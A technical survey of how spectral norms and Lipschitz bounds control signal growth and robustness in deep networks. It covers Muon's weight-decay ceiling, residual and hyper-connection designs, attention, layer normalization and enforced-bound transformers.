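Most recent work on fixed norms aims at certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to the input won't change the network's prediction. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound from Fazlyab and colleagues guarantees this for any change shorter than the gap between its two highest scores divided by √2. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that a change of length 0.07 was enough to bring an ordinary ResNet-56 to its decision boundary, even though the gap between its two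 highest scores was 10.2. For a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the prediction on the same image was guaranteed for changes up to length 0.24.

The largest such networks now have billions of parameters. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports the best certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. It avoids convolutions, for which nobody has found a way to update a kernel directly while keeping the constraint exact. Each layer multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels to neighbouring pixels, and multiplies by the matrix's transpose. All three operations preserve length, and the optimizer updates the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, so training needs no power iteration. The software library *Orthogonium* (2025) collects many of the orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers.

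More data improves these networks slowly. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert (2025), who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percent.

The guarantees also depend on the software that computes them. Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certification program and in the process found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, that implementation certified a model as robust on 98.42 percent of MNIST test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. Brau and colleagues are wary of training in low precision, as *LipNeXt* does, because rounding errors can push a matrix slightly away from orthogonality.

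### Muon and the ceiling from weight decay

Some training methods limit the spectral norm without ever calculating it. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a running average of recent gradients for each weight matrix and replaces all its non-zero singular values by 1. The result, O, has spectral norm 1 whatever the size of the gradient. Muon usually comes with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, one step is

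W ← W + η(O − λW) = (1 − ηλ)W + ηO.

Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, derive a ceiling from this. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so as long as ηλ is at most 1,

‖W_new‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η.

The right-hand side equals ‖W‖ when ηλ‖W‖ = η, that is, when ‖W‖ = 1/λ. At that point the decay removes as much as the largest possible update can add. Subtracting 1/λ from both sides gives

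‖W_new‖ − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(‖W‖ − 1/λ),

so any excess over 1/λ shrinks by at least the factor 1 − ηλ at every step, and a matrix that starts below the ceiling never crosses it. If the updates have norm up to b instead of 1, the ceiling is b/λ.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes a geometric version of this argument by Sfyraki and Wang (2025). The step moves W a fraction ηλ of the way towards O/λ, which has norm 1/λ. Matrices of norm at most 1/λ form a convex set, so the line segment between any two of them stays inside it.

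How close the norm gets to the ceiling depends on the updates. If O were the same orthogonal matrix at every step, W would converge to O/λ, with every singular value at the ceiling. If successive updates pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and the typical gain of W would settle near √(η/(2λ)). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.07, compared with a ceiling of 10. At these settings the norm also approaches the ceiling slowly, because the gap closes by at most 0.01 percent per step.

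Chen and colleagues measured singular values in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with strong weight decay (λ = 2). Values that started above the ceiling of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The ceilings for λ = 2 and λ = 4 also held in a ResNet-50, an image transformer and two language models of 100 and 300 million parameters. A norm of 0.5 in every layer would make a plain ReLU network a strong contraction, but these architectures have normalization layers that rescale the signal.

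Weight decay is usually much weaker. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) uses coefficients λ of at most 0.2, which put the ceiling on the spectral norm at 5 or more. For 24 matrices that each have a norm of 5, the bound on the norm of their product would be about 6 × 10¹⁶. Muon's ceiling guarantees that a ReLU layer contracts only if λ is above 1. For tighter control, Newhouse and colleagues (2025) cap the singular values directly.

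The derivation works for any norm in which the updates are bounded, but a bound in another norm can allow a much larger spectral norm. The optimizer Lion changes every weight by the same amount, up or down, so by the same argument each entry of the matrix has magnitude at most 1/λ. An n × n matrix with entries of that size can have a spectral norm of n/λ, which for a width of 4,096 is 4,096 times Muon's bound of 1/λ.

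Muon also does not usually update the last matrix of a language model, which turns the final signal into a score for each word or word fragment. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard recipes use the older optimizer AdamW there, so the ceiling does not apply. The paper also argues that the spectral norm is the wrong measure for this matrix. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally and leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a vector of length 1, this change has a spectral norm of about 224.

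## Residual connections and mixing between streams

Most networks with dozens of layers or more add each layer's input back to its output. He and colleagues introduced these residual connections in 2016, in image classifiers called ResNets. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), ResNets were the first deep networks that anyone successfully trained with several thousand layers. A residual layer computes

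F(x) = x + g(x),

where the residual branch g is a short stack of ordinary layers. The product bound still limits g. Adding x back changes what that limit implies, because a small branch now leaves the signal almost unchanged instead of shrinking it almost to zero.

### A floor as well as a ceiling

Suppose the branch has Lipschitz constant K below 1. Two inputs x and y then give branch outputs that differ by at most K‖x − y‖. If this difference points the same way as x − y, the layer stretches the distance by at most 1 + K. If it points exactly the opposite way, at least 1 − K of the distance remains. In all cases,

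(1 − K)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ (1 + K)‖x − y‖.

The singular values of the layer's Jacobian therefore all lie between 1 − K and 1 + K. The layer scales the norm of the backward gradient by a factor in the same range.

| K of each branch | Floor after 50 layers | Ceiling after 50 layers | Ceiling for 50 branches without the added input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 2.7 | 10⁻⁸⁵ |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 117 | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
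| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

A plain ReLU layer has no such lower bound. In a residual layer, the branch may lose some directions entirely, because the added input still carries them. Limiting the spectral norms is therefore enough to rule out vanishing, as long as the limit keeps K below 1.

A residual layer x + g(x) scales distances between inputs by at least 1 − K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the branch g. This lower bound is zero at K = 1. For example, g(x) = −x has Lipschitz constant 1 and makes the layer output zero for every input. Ordinary training does not keep K below 1, and in transformers the branch contains attention, for which weight norms alone do not give a Lipschitz constant.

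### Scaling branches with depth

If K = c/L in a network of L layers, the upper bound (1 + c/L)ᴸ stays below eᶜ at any depth, and the lower bound (1 − c/L)ᴸ approaches e⁻ᶜ. The row with K = 0.02 corresponds to c = 1 at 50 layers. With the same c at 1,000 layers, the bounds are 0.37 and 2.72, almost the same as at 50. Dividing every branch by L therefore gives a guarantee that does not weaken with depth, provided the undivided branches have a common Lipschitz constant.

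This guarantee allows for the worst case, in which all the branches add vectors in the same direction. Branches with independent random weights add vectors in unrelated directions, so the squares of their lengths add up, not the lengths. A larger factor of 1/√L is then small enough to limit growth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (2023) analyses layers of the form x + (1/√L)·Wφ(x), where φ is ReLU and the weights have variance 1/n. Because ReLU halves the mean squared signal, each layer multiplies the mean squared length by 1 + 1/(2L). After 50 layers the root-mean-square length has grown by 28 percent. Without the factor it would have grown about 25,000-fold. With a factor of 1/L it would have grown by half a percent, so the branches would hardly affect the signal at the start of training.

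However, scaling by 1/√L does not preserve the worst-case guarantee. Each W has spectral norm close to 2, so at 50 layers K can be as large as 0.28, and the upper bound on expansion, (1 + K)^50, is about 260,000.

*Field theory for optimal signal propagation in ResNets* (2023) derives the same factor by a different method. In random residual networks, the output is most sensitive to differences between inputs when the branch scale is proportional to 1/√L, and much smaller scales reduce the network to a single layer. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) shows that, with this scaling, training has a well-defined limit at infinite depth and good hyperparameters carry over from shallow to deep networks.

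*On residual network depth* (2025) compares the factors 1, 1/√L and 1/L in convolutional networks without normalization on CIFAR-10. With a factor of 1, the networks became hard to train as depth grew. With 1/L, very deep networks trained stably but were less accurate than normalized ones. With 1/√L, they also trained stably, and their accuracy was comparable to that of normalized networks. Stable training therefore did not require the strict guarantee that 1/L provides, at least on this task.

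### Invertible residual networks

If K is below 1, a residual layer never maps two different inputs to the same output. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) uses this to run a network backwards. It recovers x from the output y by solving x = y − g(x). The right-hand side is a contraction in x, so repeated substitution converges to the only solution.

They enforce the condition by estimating each convolution's true spectral norm with power iteration and scaling the weights down whenever the estimate exceeds a limit c below 1. Their CIFAR-10 network has 54 residual layers. Each branch has three convolutions, so its K is at most c³.

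| Limit c | K at most | Floor for 54 layers | Ceiling for 54 layers | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | – | 6.69% |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 2 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10¹² | 6.78% |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁶ | 6.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0007 | 580 | 8.71% |

Guaranteeing that an inverse exists hardly affected accuracy. But the floor at c = 0.9 is too low to be useful for ruling out vanishing signals, and the limit that gives a meaningful floor raised the error by two percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 23.97 percent without a limit to 29.45 percent at c = 0.5.

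Training alone does not always keep the layers invertible. The iteration failed to recover the input images from the features of an unconstrained network trained on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded for one trained on MNIST. Behrmann and colleagues found it hard to predict which unconstrained networks would be invertible.

### A weighted average of input and branch

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, shrink the input slightly as well as the branch. Each of L layers computes

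((L − 1)/L)·x + (1/L)·g(x).

If g has Lipschitz constant at most 1, a layer that computes ((L − 1)/L)x + g(x)/L has constant at most (L − 1)/L + 1/L = 1, so a network of L such layers is non-expansive at any depth. Each layer also preserves at least (L − 1)/L − 1/L = 1 − 2/L of the distance between any two inputs. Over 50 layers, the network preserves between 13 and 100 percent of that distance, and the lower bound approaches e⁻², or 13.5 percent, as depth goes to infinity. If the layers instead compute x + g(x)/L, without shrinking the input, the range over 50 layers is 36 to 270 percent.

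Large and colleagues are mainly interested in the effect on training. A gradient step is reliable only while the gradient changes little along it, so a bound on how quickly the gradient changes limits the step size. They prove that, for this weighted average, the bound on the network's second derivatives does not depend on depth. The proof measures weight changes in a norm that combines the layers' own norms, and it assumes that g stays non-expansive, which for linear layers requires a limit on the spectral norm. In their experiments, they started with weights that satisfied this limit but did not enforce it during training. With updates rescaled in the combined norm, a learning rate tuned on a small model worked well for much wider and deeper ones, for both image classifiers and GPT language models.

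### Several streams and a learned mixing matrix

In an ordinary residual network, the signal passes from layer to layer along a single path, which the layers only add to. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, widened this path to several parallel streams, usually four, and let the network learn how to combine them. If the rows of X are the streams, one layer computes

X ← HX + p·f(rX),

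where the row of weights r combines the streams into one input for the branch f, the column of weights p distributes the branch's output over the streams, and the small matrix H mixes the streams with one another. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is an ordinary residual layer. Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, found significant improvements over ordinary residual connections in language models and image models.

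Mixing the streams brings back the problem that residual connections solved. The input signal reaches layer L multiplied by the mixing matrices Hᴸ ⋯ H¹, so if the gain of each matrix differs slightly from 1, the differences compound with depth.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this at DeepSeek in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The model's error and the size of its gradients both jumped around training step 12,000. The gain of the composite matrix Hᴸ ⋯ H¹ reached a peak of about 3,000. Even so, the unconstrained model beat the single-stream baseline on all eight benchmarks, for example scoring 53.2 percent against 46.7 percent on grade-school mathematics problems. Most of the design's reduction in training error came from the learned H, which accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027.

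Their remedy is to make every H doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. They use the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which starts from a matrix of positive numbers and alternately rescales its columns and rows to sum to 1, and run it for 20 rounds. The composite gain then stayed below about 1.6. The final training error was 0.021 below the baseline's, and the constrained model scored higher than the unconstrained one on seven of the eight benchmarks. Training took 6.7 percent longer with four streams than with one.

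Xie and colleagues measured gain as the largest sum of absolute values in any row for the forward pass and in any column for the backward pass, averaged over the tokens of a text, rather than as the spectral norm. Like the row sum in Hochreiter's example, this measures a signal by its largest entry. For a 4 × 4 matrix, a row sum of 3,000 implies a spectral norm between 1,500 and 6,000, so the explosion appears by either measure.

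### Why doubly stochastic matrices never lengthen a signal

Let H be doubly stochastic and y = Hx. Each yᵢ is a weighted average of the entries of x, with the entries hᵢⱼ of row i as weights. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

yᵢ² ≤ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ xⱼ².

Adding these inequalities over all rows gives each xⱼ² a total weight equal to the sum of column j, which is 1. So ‖y‖² ≤ ‖x‖², and the spectral norm is at most 1. A vector of equal entries passes through unchanged, so the norm is exactly 1.

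The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic, so the composite has spectral norm 1 at any depth. Both the row and column conditions are needed. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has row sums of 1 but column sums of 2 and 0, and its spectral norm is √2.

Twenty rounds of rescaling may not be enough to make every row and column sum to 1. For example, the algorithm eventually turns the positive matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0.0000001, 1) into almost exactly the identity, but after 20 rounds the first row is still (0.976, 0.024) and the second column sums to 1.024. Multiplying 60 copies of this 20-round result gives a matrix whose columns sum to about 0.23 and 1.77.

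Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found errors like this in a trained model with 0.75 billion parameters. Column sums reached 2.0 in single layers and 3.6 in the composite over 28 layers, and the composite's spectral norm rose with depth. Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, warn that the norm is uncontrolled when the algorithm stops early. They replace the algorithm with Newton's method, which has only three unknowns for four streams and runs over 20 times faster on large batches.

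The warning is too strong for the procedure that Xie and colleagues describe, in which each round ends by rescaling the rows. Each row then sums to 1, apart from rounding, as does each row of any product of these matrices. No output entry can exceed the largest input entry, so with four streams the product's spectral norm is at most √4 = 2. The column sums can still drift from 1, which changes the mean of the streams.

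The drift may also have little effect on accuracy. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) compared the Sinkhorn version with several exact parameterizations in small language models. Over five random seeds, the Sinkhorn version had a validation error of 3.483, and the exact ones had errors between 3.486 and 3.487. In another run, an exact version did better by 0.008.

### The mean survives and the differences fade

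A spectral norm of 1 keeps the signal from exploding, but parts of it can still vanish. With two streams, the doubly stochastic matrix H with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns channel values of 5 and 3 into 4.8 and 3.2. The mean is still 4, but the difference has shrunk from 2 to 1.6, and every further layer multiplies it by 0.8 again. After 60 layers (30 transformer blocks, counting each as two layers), the difference is 0.8⁶⁰, or about 0.0000015, of its original size. The difference between the streams' gradients shrinks by the same factor during backpropagation.

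The streams do not become identical, because the branches keep adding to them. If each layer keeps 0.8 of the existing difference between the streams and adds a new difference of size d, the total settles at d/(1 − 0.8) = 5d. Only 11 percent of a difference remains after ten layers, so the gap between the streams mostly reflects recent layers.

Among doubly stochastic matrices, only permutation matrices, which reorder the streams without blending them, preserve every difference. A matrix preserves length in all directions only if the squared entries in each row add up to 1. Since the entries of a doubly stochastic matrix are non-negative and each row also sums to 1, this is possible only if one entry in each row is 1 and the rest are 0. Any doubly stochastic matrix that blends streams therefore shrinks some differences.

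Trained models mostly do not mix their streams. Liu and colleagues examined three doubly stochastic designs in the 0.75-billion-parameter model. In each, the largest entry in a typical row of H was between 0.9 and 1.0 and almost always lay on the diagonal. The streams were about as similar to one another as in a model with H fixed at the identity. Liu and colleagues suggest that H stays near the identity, where training starts, because mixing would reduce the differences between streams.

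*cmHC* (2026) offers a different explanation. When the researchers started training near another permutation, H stayed near that one instead. They attribute this to how H is computed, which gives the largest updates to the permutation that dominates at the start. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every permutation preserves all differences between streams.

### Allowing negative weights

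Liu and colleagues allow negative entries but keep the row and column sums at 1 and require a spectral norm of 1. Any such matrix H is the sum of J, which replaces every stream with the mean, and a matrix D that acts only on the differences between streams. The two parts have perpendicular outputs, so the spectral norm of H is the larger of 1 and ‖D‖. They keep ‖D‖ at or below 1 exactly by building D from rotations and singular values between −1 and 1.

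With two streams this allows nothing new. With three, it allows for example

| | Stream 1 | Stream 2 | Stream 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stream 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| New stream 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| New stream 3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

which blends all three streams and preserves the length of every signal. It is a rotation by 60 degrees around the direction in which all streams are equal.

They trained three language models of 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters with each design. The table shows average accuracy over eight benchmarks, in percent.

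| Model | One stream | Four streams, H = identity | Doubly stochastic (Sinkhorn) | Orthogonal H | Spectral sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 46.1 | 46.6 | 46.1 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemma3 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.2 | 50.7 |

Doubly stochastic mixing did no better than four streams that never mix. The spectral-sphere version scored about a point higher than both, and its matrices mixed the streams. In the Qwen3 model, the two largest singular values of D stayed near 1, while the smallest fell as low as 0.77 in some layers. The gains are modest, and Liu and colleagues have not tested the design on larger models.

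The orthogonal version shows that controlling the spectral norm of the mixing matrices does not guarantee a stable network. With an orthogonal H in every layer, the composite preserves every length exactly, yet the gradients in these models stayed large and oscillated throughout training. Gradients in the spectral-sphere models soon settled at a low level. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mean across the streams, which an orthogonal matrix can turn into differences between them.

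### Forcing a little mixing

*cmHC* keeps the doubly stochastic constraint but prevents H from staying too close to a permutation by replacing H with aH + (1 − a)J, which pulls every entry towards the average. For a = 0.96 and four streams, the identity becomes a matrix with 0.97 on the diagonal and 0.01 elsewhere. The result is still doubly stochastic, but it multiplies the differences between streams by at most a.

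That small change compounds, so they apply it only in the first few layers. They compared the options in a GPT-2-style model with 48 layers and 360 million parameters:

| Design | Largest share of a stream difference that 48 mixing steps can preserve | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | – | 3.2442 |
| Four streams, unconstrained H | no limit | 3.2356 |
| Four streams, H = identity | 1 | 3.1909 |
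| Doubly stochastic (Sinkhorn) | about 1 | 3.1920 |
| a = 0.96 in the first two layers | 0.92 | 3.1904 |
| a = 0.96 in all layers | 0.14 | 3.2026 |
| a = 0.8 in all layers | 0.00002 | 3.2119 |
| a = 0.6 in all layers | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.2169 |

The error rises steadily as the mixing preserves less, as the two-stream example suggests, and it rises more in deeper networks. Going from a = 0.96 to 0.6 in all layers raised the error by 0.004 at 12 layers and by 0.014 at 48. Mild mixing in two layers was only 0.0005 better than no mixing, well within the variation between runs, so nearly all of the improvement over one stream came from having four streams.

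The advantage over Sinkhorn mixing was also small in a model with 6 billion parameters, where the training error was 0.002 lower after 71,500 steps. In a model with 300 billion parameters, the training error was 0.016 lower and the gradients were smaller and smoother, but that comparison covers only the first 2,000 steps.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) lists further analyses that found uneven use of the streams and redundancy between them, and proposes a simpler design that returns to plain addition. *GHC* (2026) also describes a variant that fixes H at the identity. Fixing H this way restores the lower and upper bounds of an ordinary residual layer. If the branch has Lipschitz constant K and K‖p‖‖r‖ is below 1, the layer scales differences in the whole set of streams by a factor between 1 − K‖p‖‖r‖ and 1 + K‖p‖‖r‖. With four streams, reading weights of 1/4 and writing weights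 of 1, ‖r‖ is 1/2 and ‖p‖ is 2, so the bounds are the same as for a single stream.

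## Attention and normalization layers, where weight norms alone give no bound

The floor and ceiling for a residual layer require its branch to have a Lipschitz constant K. In a ReLU branch, the spectral norms of the weights give an upper bound on K. Transformers alternate between two types of branch. Attention blocks pass information between tokens (words or word fragments), and MLPs are small ordinary networks that process each token separately. Most transformers also apply layer normalization before each branch. For attention and layer normalization, the weight norms alone give no upper bound on K.

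### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention block uses three weight matrices to turn each token's vector x into a query q, a key k and a value v. A token's scores are the dot products of its query with every token's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for the token is the weighted average of the values. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the outputs are

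softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which is never longer than the longest of them, so the spectral norm of the value matrix limits the output's length relative to the longest input vector. It does not limit how much the output changes when the input changes, because each attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input. A small change in the query can change the score in proportion to the length of the key, which grows with the input.

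Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the sensitivity of dot-product self-attention to its input has no upper bound. Their argument works even when every token is a single number. Suppose there are three tokens, 0, r and −r, and the query, key and value weights all equal 1, so every spectral norm is 1. The first token's scores are all 0, so its output is the average of the three tokens, which is 0. A small change in the first token shifts the attention weights towards r or −r. The first token's output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, which is 2r²/3 + 1/3.

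| r | Slope at 0 | Output when the first token moves from 0 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.669 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

The weights are the same in every row. Since r can be arbitrarily large, the slope can be too, and no finite K bounds it for all inputs. Kim and colleagues prove the same for any width and show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not produce a bound. They warn that training may become unstable when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

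Attention has a Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. The upper bounds on this constant that Luo and colleagues review grow with the norm of the inputs and the number of tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is a mild condition in practice, because a model only receives finitely many inputs. This guarantees that a constant exists, but its size depends on how large the signals are when they reach each attention block.

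Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, L2 attention, which computes queries and keys with the same weight matrix and scores each pair by minus the squared distance between them. In the example, a token at 0 gives little weight to distant tokens under L2 attention, and the slope is at most about 1.65 for every r. Their bound for the whole layer holds for all inputs and grows with the number of tokens N roughly as √N·log N. For 1,024 tokens, one head (a single set of query, key and value matrices) of width 64 and weight norms of 1, the bound is about 75.

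### What layer normalization does to differences

Layer normalization subtracts the mean m of a token's n entries and divides by their standard deviation s:

z = (x − m)/s.

Normalization caps the size of the signal because its output has length √n however large the input is. A learned scale and shift usually follow, and they can change this length.

To find its effect on differences, add a small vector u to x. The mean changes by the average ū of u's entries, and the standard deviation changes by (z·u)/n. The output therefore changes by

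(1/s) · (u − ū − z(z·u)/n).

The bracket removes the part of u that shifts all entries equally and the part along z, and the factor 1/s scales the rest. The Jacobian thus has n − 2 singular values equal to 1/s and two equal to 0.

Normalization turns the vector (1.01, 0.99, 1.01, 0.99), which has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01, into (1, −1, 1, −1). Adding (0.001, 0.001, −0.001, −0.001) to the input changes the output to about (1.09, −0.90, 0.90, −1.09). Each output entry moves by about 0.1, a hundred times the change in the input. If the input entries had a standard deviation of 10, normalization would instead shrink the input change to about a tenth of its size.

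Layer normalization therefore expands differences between signals with a small spread and contracts differences between signals with a large one. Its gain grows without limit as the spread approaches zero, but implementations add a small constant ε to the variance, which limits the gain to 1/√ε. With ε = 0.00001 this limit is about 316, and 24 such layers would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to a product bound.

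Normalization directly after a weight matrix cancels the matrix's scale. Multiplying W by 10 makes the spread of Wx ten times larger, and dividing by that spread undoes the change. Suppose W is a wide Gaussian matrix with typical gain σ and the entries of x have root-mean-square size a. The spread of Wx is then about σa, so the matrix and normalization together multiply a typical small difference by about σ/(σa) = 1/a. Whether they expand or contract differences depends on the size of the signal, not on σ.

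Normalization before an attention block keeps the block's inputs at a fixed size, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on those inputs. The same limit on size keeps the state of a looped transformer bounded. But without ε in its denominator, normalization has no global Lipschitz constant, so neither does normalization followed by attention.

### How to recover a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalization and instead limited the size of the signal by constraining the weights. They measured a token's size by its root-mean-square (RMS) value and a text's size by that of its largest token. The matching norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can scale a vector's RMS value. Below, ‖·‖ denotes each of these measures.

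Some attention layers divide the dot product of a query q and a key k by their dimension d instead of √d. If the entries of q and k are random with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product is typically around √d in size, but it reaches about d when the vectors line up. It can never exceed ‖q‖‖k‖, which is about d for such vectors, so dividing by d keeps their score to at most about 1.

A change Δq in the queries then changes each score by at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖. If no score changes by more than δ, the absolute changes in a token's softmax weights add up to at most δ, so the output changes by at most ‖Δq‖‖k‖‖v‖. The same argument applies to the keys. A change in the values passes through a weighted average, which cannot enlarge it. Together, the output of attention changes by at most

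max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)) · (‖Δq‖ + ‖Δk‖ + ‖Δv‖).

For the tokens 0, r and −r, the first factor is r² when r exceeds 1, which matches the growth of the slope in the table. If queries, keys and values all have size at most 1, the factor is 1. Because all three come from the same input, the bound counts a change in the input three times, so Newhouse and colleagues multiply the output of attention by 1/3.

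They also divide GELU by its maximum slope, 1.1289, and use the weighted residual average of Large and colleagues, which gives each branch a weight of α = 1/L in a network with L residual connections. Their algorithm then makes two passes through the network.

1. It limits the signal's size. The embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, have size at most 1. An attention block multiplies the size a by at most ‖W_V‖‖W_out‖, where W_V produces the values and W_out follows the averaging, and an MLP by at most the product of its two weight norms. If the product is P, the residual average gives a new limit of (1 − α)a + αPa.
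2. It limits the Lipschitz constant. The sizes from the first pass give each attention block a constant K_block, and the weight norms give one for each MLP. If K is the limit so far, the next one is (1 − α)K + αK·K_block.

The published formula for an MLP divides by 1.1289 a second time, although the rescaled GELU already accounts for that factor. Correcting this would raise the bound for the paper's largest network, which has 12 MLPs, by a factor of at most 1.1289¹², or about 4.

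If every weight norm is at most 1, the signal never exceeds size 1, and every block is non-expansive, as is the whole network at any depth. With larger norms, the bound grows quickly. In a network with 24 residual connections and all weight norms at 16, each connection can multiply the signal's size by about 11, so the limit on the size reaches about 10²⁵ by the last one. Each attention block's constant contains the square of the size limit at that block, so the exponent of the final bound grows with the square of the depth.

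### Capping the singular values

To hold the norms at a chosen limit σ_max, Newhouse and colleagues replace every singular value above the limit by σ_max and leave the others alone. Their method, the spectral soft cap, approximates this with two matrix operations:

W ← W − αWWᵀW, then W ← W + αWWᵀW.

Here α is the strength of the cap. The operations keep the singular directions. They change each singular value s to s − αs³, and then apply the same formula with a plus sign. The cubes make the effect strong for large singular values and negligible for small ones.

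Muon's updates have a known spectral norm, so the strength can be set just high enough to cancel the largest possible growth in one step. For example, if the limit is 1 and a step can raise the norm to 1.1, a strength of about 0.159 brings 1.1 back to 1 and changes a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.498. Spectral normalization would divide the whole matrix by 1.1, reducing the 0.5 to 0.455. Newhouse and colleagues prove that with the right strength, a root of a fourth-degree polynomial, a matrix that starts within the limit stays within it.

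The proof does not cover AdamW, whose updates have no fixed spectral norm. For AdamW, the paper tries a "spectral hammer", which resets only the largest singular value to σ_max at each step. Several singular values can grow in one step, so the hammer does not guarantee that the spectral norm stays at or below σ_max, and it failed to keep the norm down in the paper's tests with Muon.

### Small networks

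Newhouse and colleagues ran about 2,400 training runs of three-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10 and small transformers on Shakespeare's text. Networks trained with Muon reached lower errors at lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW. Of seven ways to limit the weights under Muon, only spectral normalization, the soft cap and a closer approximation called the hard cap came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay on CIFAR-10.

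They then compared two of the CIFAR-10 networks, both with an accuracy of about 45 percent. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both bounds use the RMS norm. An image has 3,072 numbers and the output has 10, so dividing by √(3,072/10) ≈ 17.5 gives Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. The first network is therefore non-expansive in the Euclidean norm.

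On 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as attacks grew stronger. It was also less confident in the correct class without an attack. The two networks were trained with different optimizers and learning rates, so the comparison does not show that the bound alone made the difference.

On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with a guaranteed bound below 2 and no layer normalization predicted 60 percent of characters correctly. Its validation error was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a well-known baseline that was twice as deep and trained for 2.5 times as many steps. The best error, 1.20, came from a network with a bound of 6.02. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned, and it also used a different optimizer. Their own model required giving each residual layer half the learning rate of the layer after it, an adjustment they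 can't explain.

### Language models with 145 million parameters

The larger experiments start from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Newhouse and colleagues removed its normalization layers and other stabilizing techniques, made the changes described above, and limited every weight matrix after each training step. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

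| Model | Limit σ_max | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Validation error | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Baseline in the Modula library | none | none | 37.4% | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
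| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization, 4 times the data | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| No weight limits | none | none | diverged | diverged | – |

The model with a bound of 10 has weight norms of about 1, and most of the bound comes from a factor of 8 that scales its final scores. It predicts text much worse than the baseline, with a perplexity of about 156 compared with 27. Matching the baseline required a norm limit of 16 on each matrix, and the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴.

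That bound is too large to give a useful guarantee. Even if the top score led the next by 10, the bound would guarantee the prediction only against changes of RMS size below 10⁻²⁶⁰. With all norms at 16, the calculation allows signals of size 10²⁵, but the largest actual single activation over 393,000 tokens was 160. Newhouse and colleagues think the bound is probably loose and suggest tightening it with methods like those of Fazlyab and colleagues.

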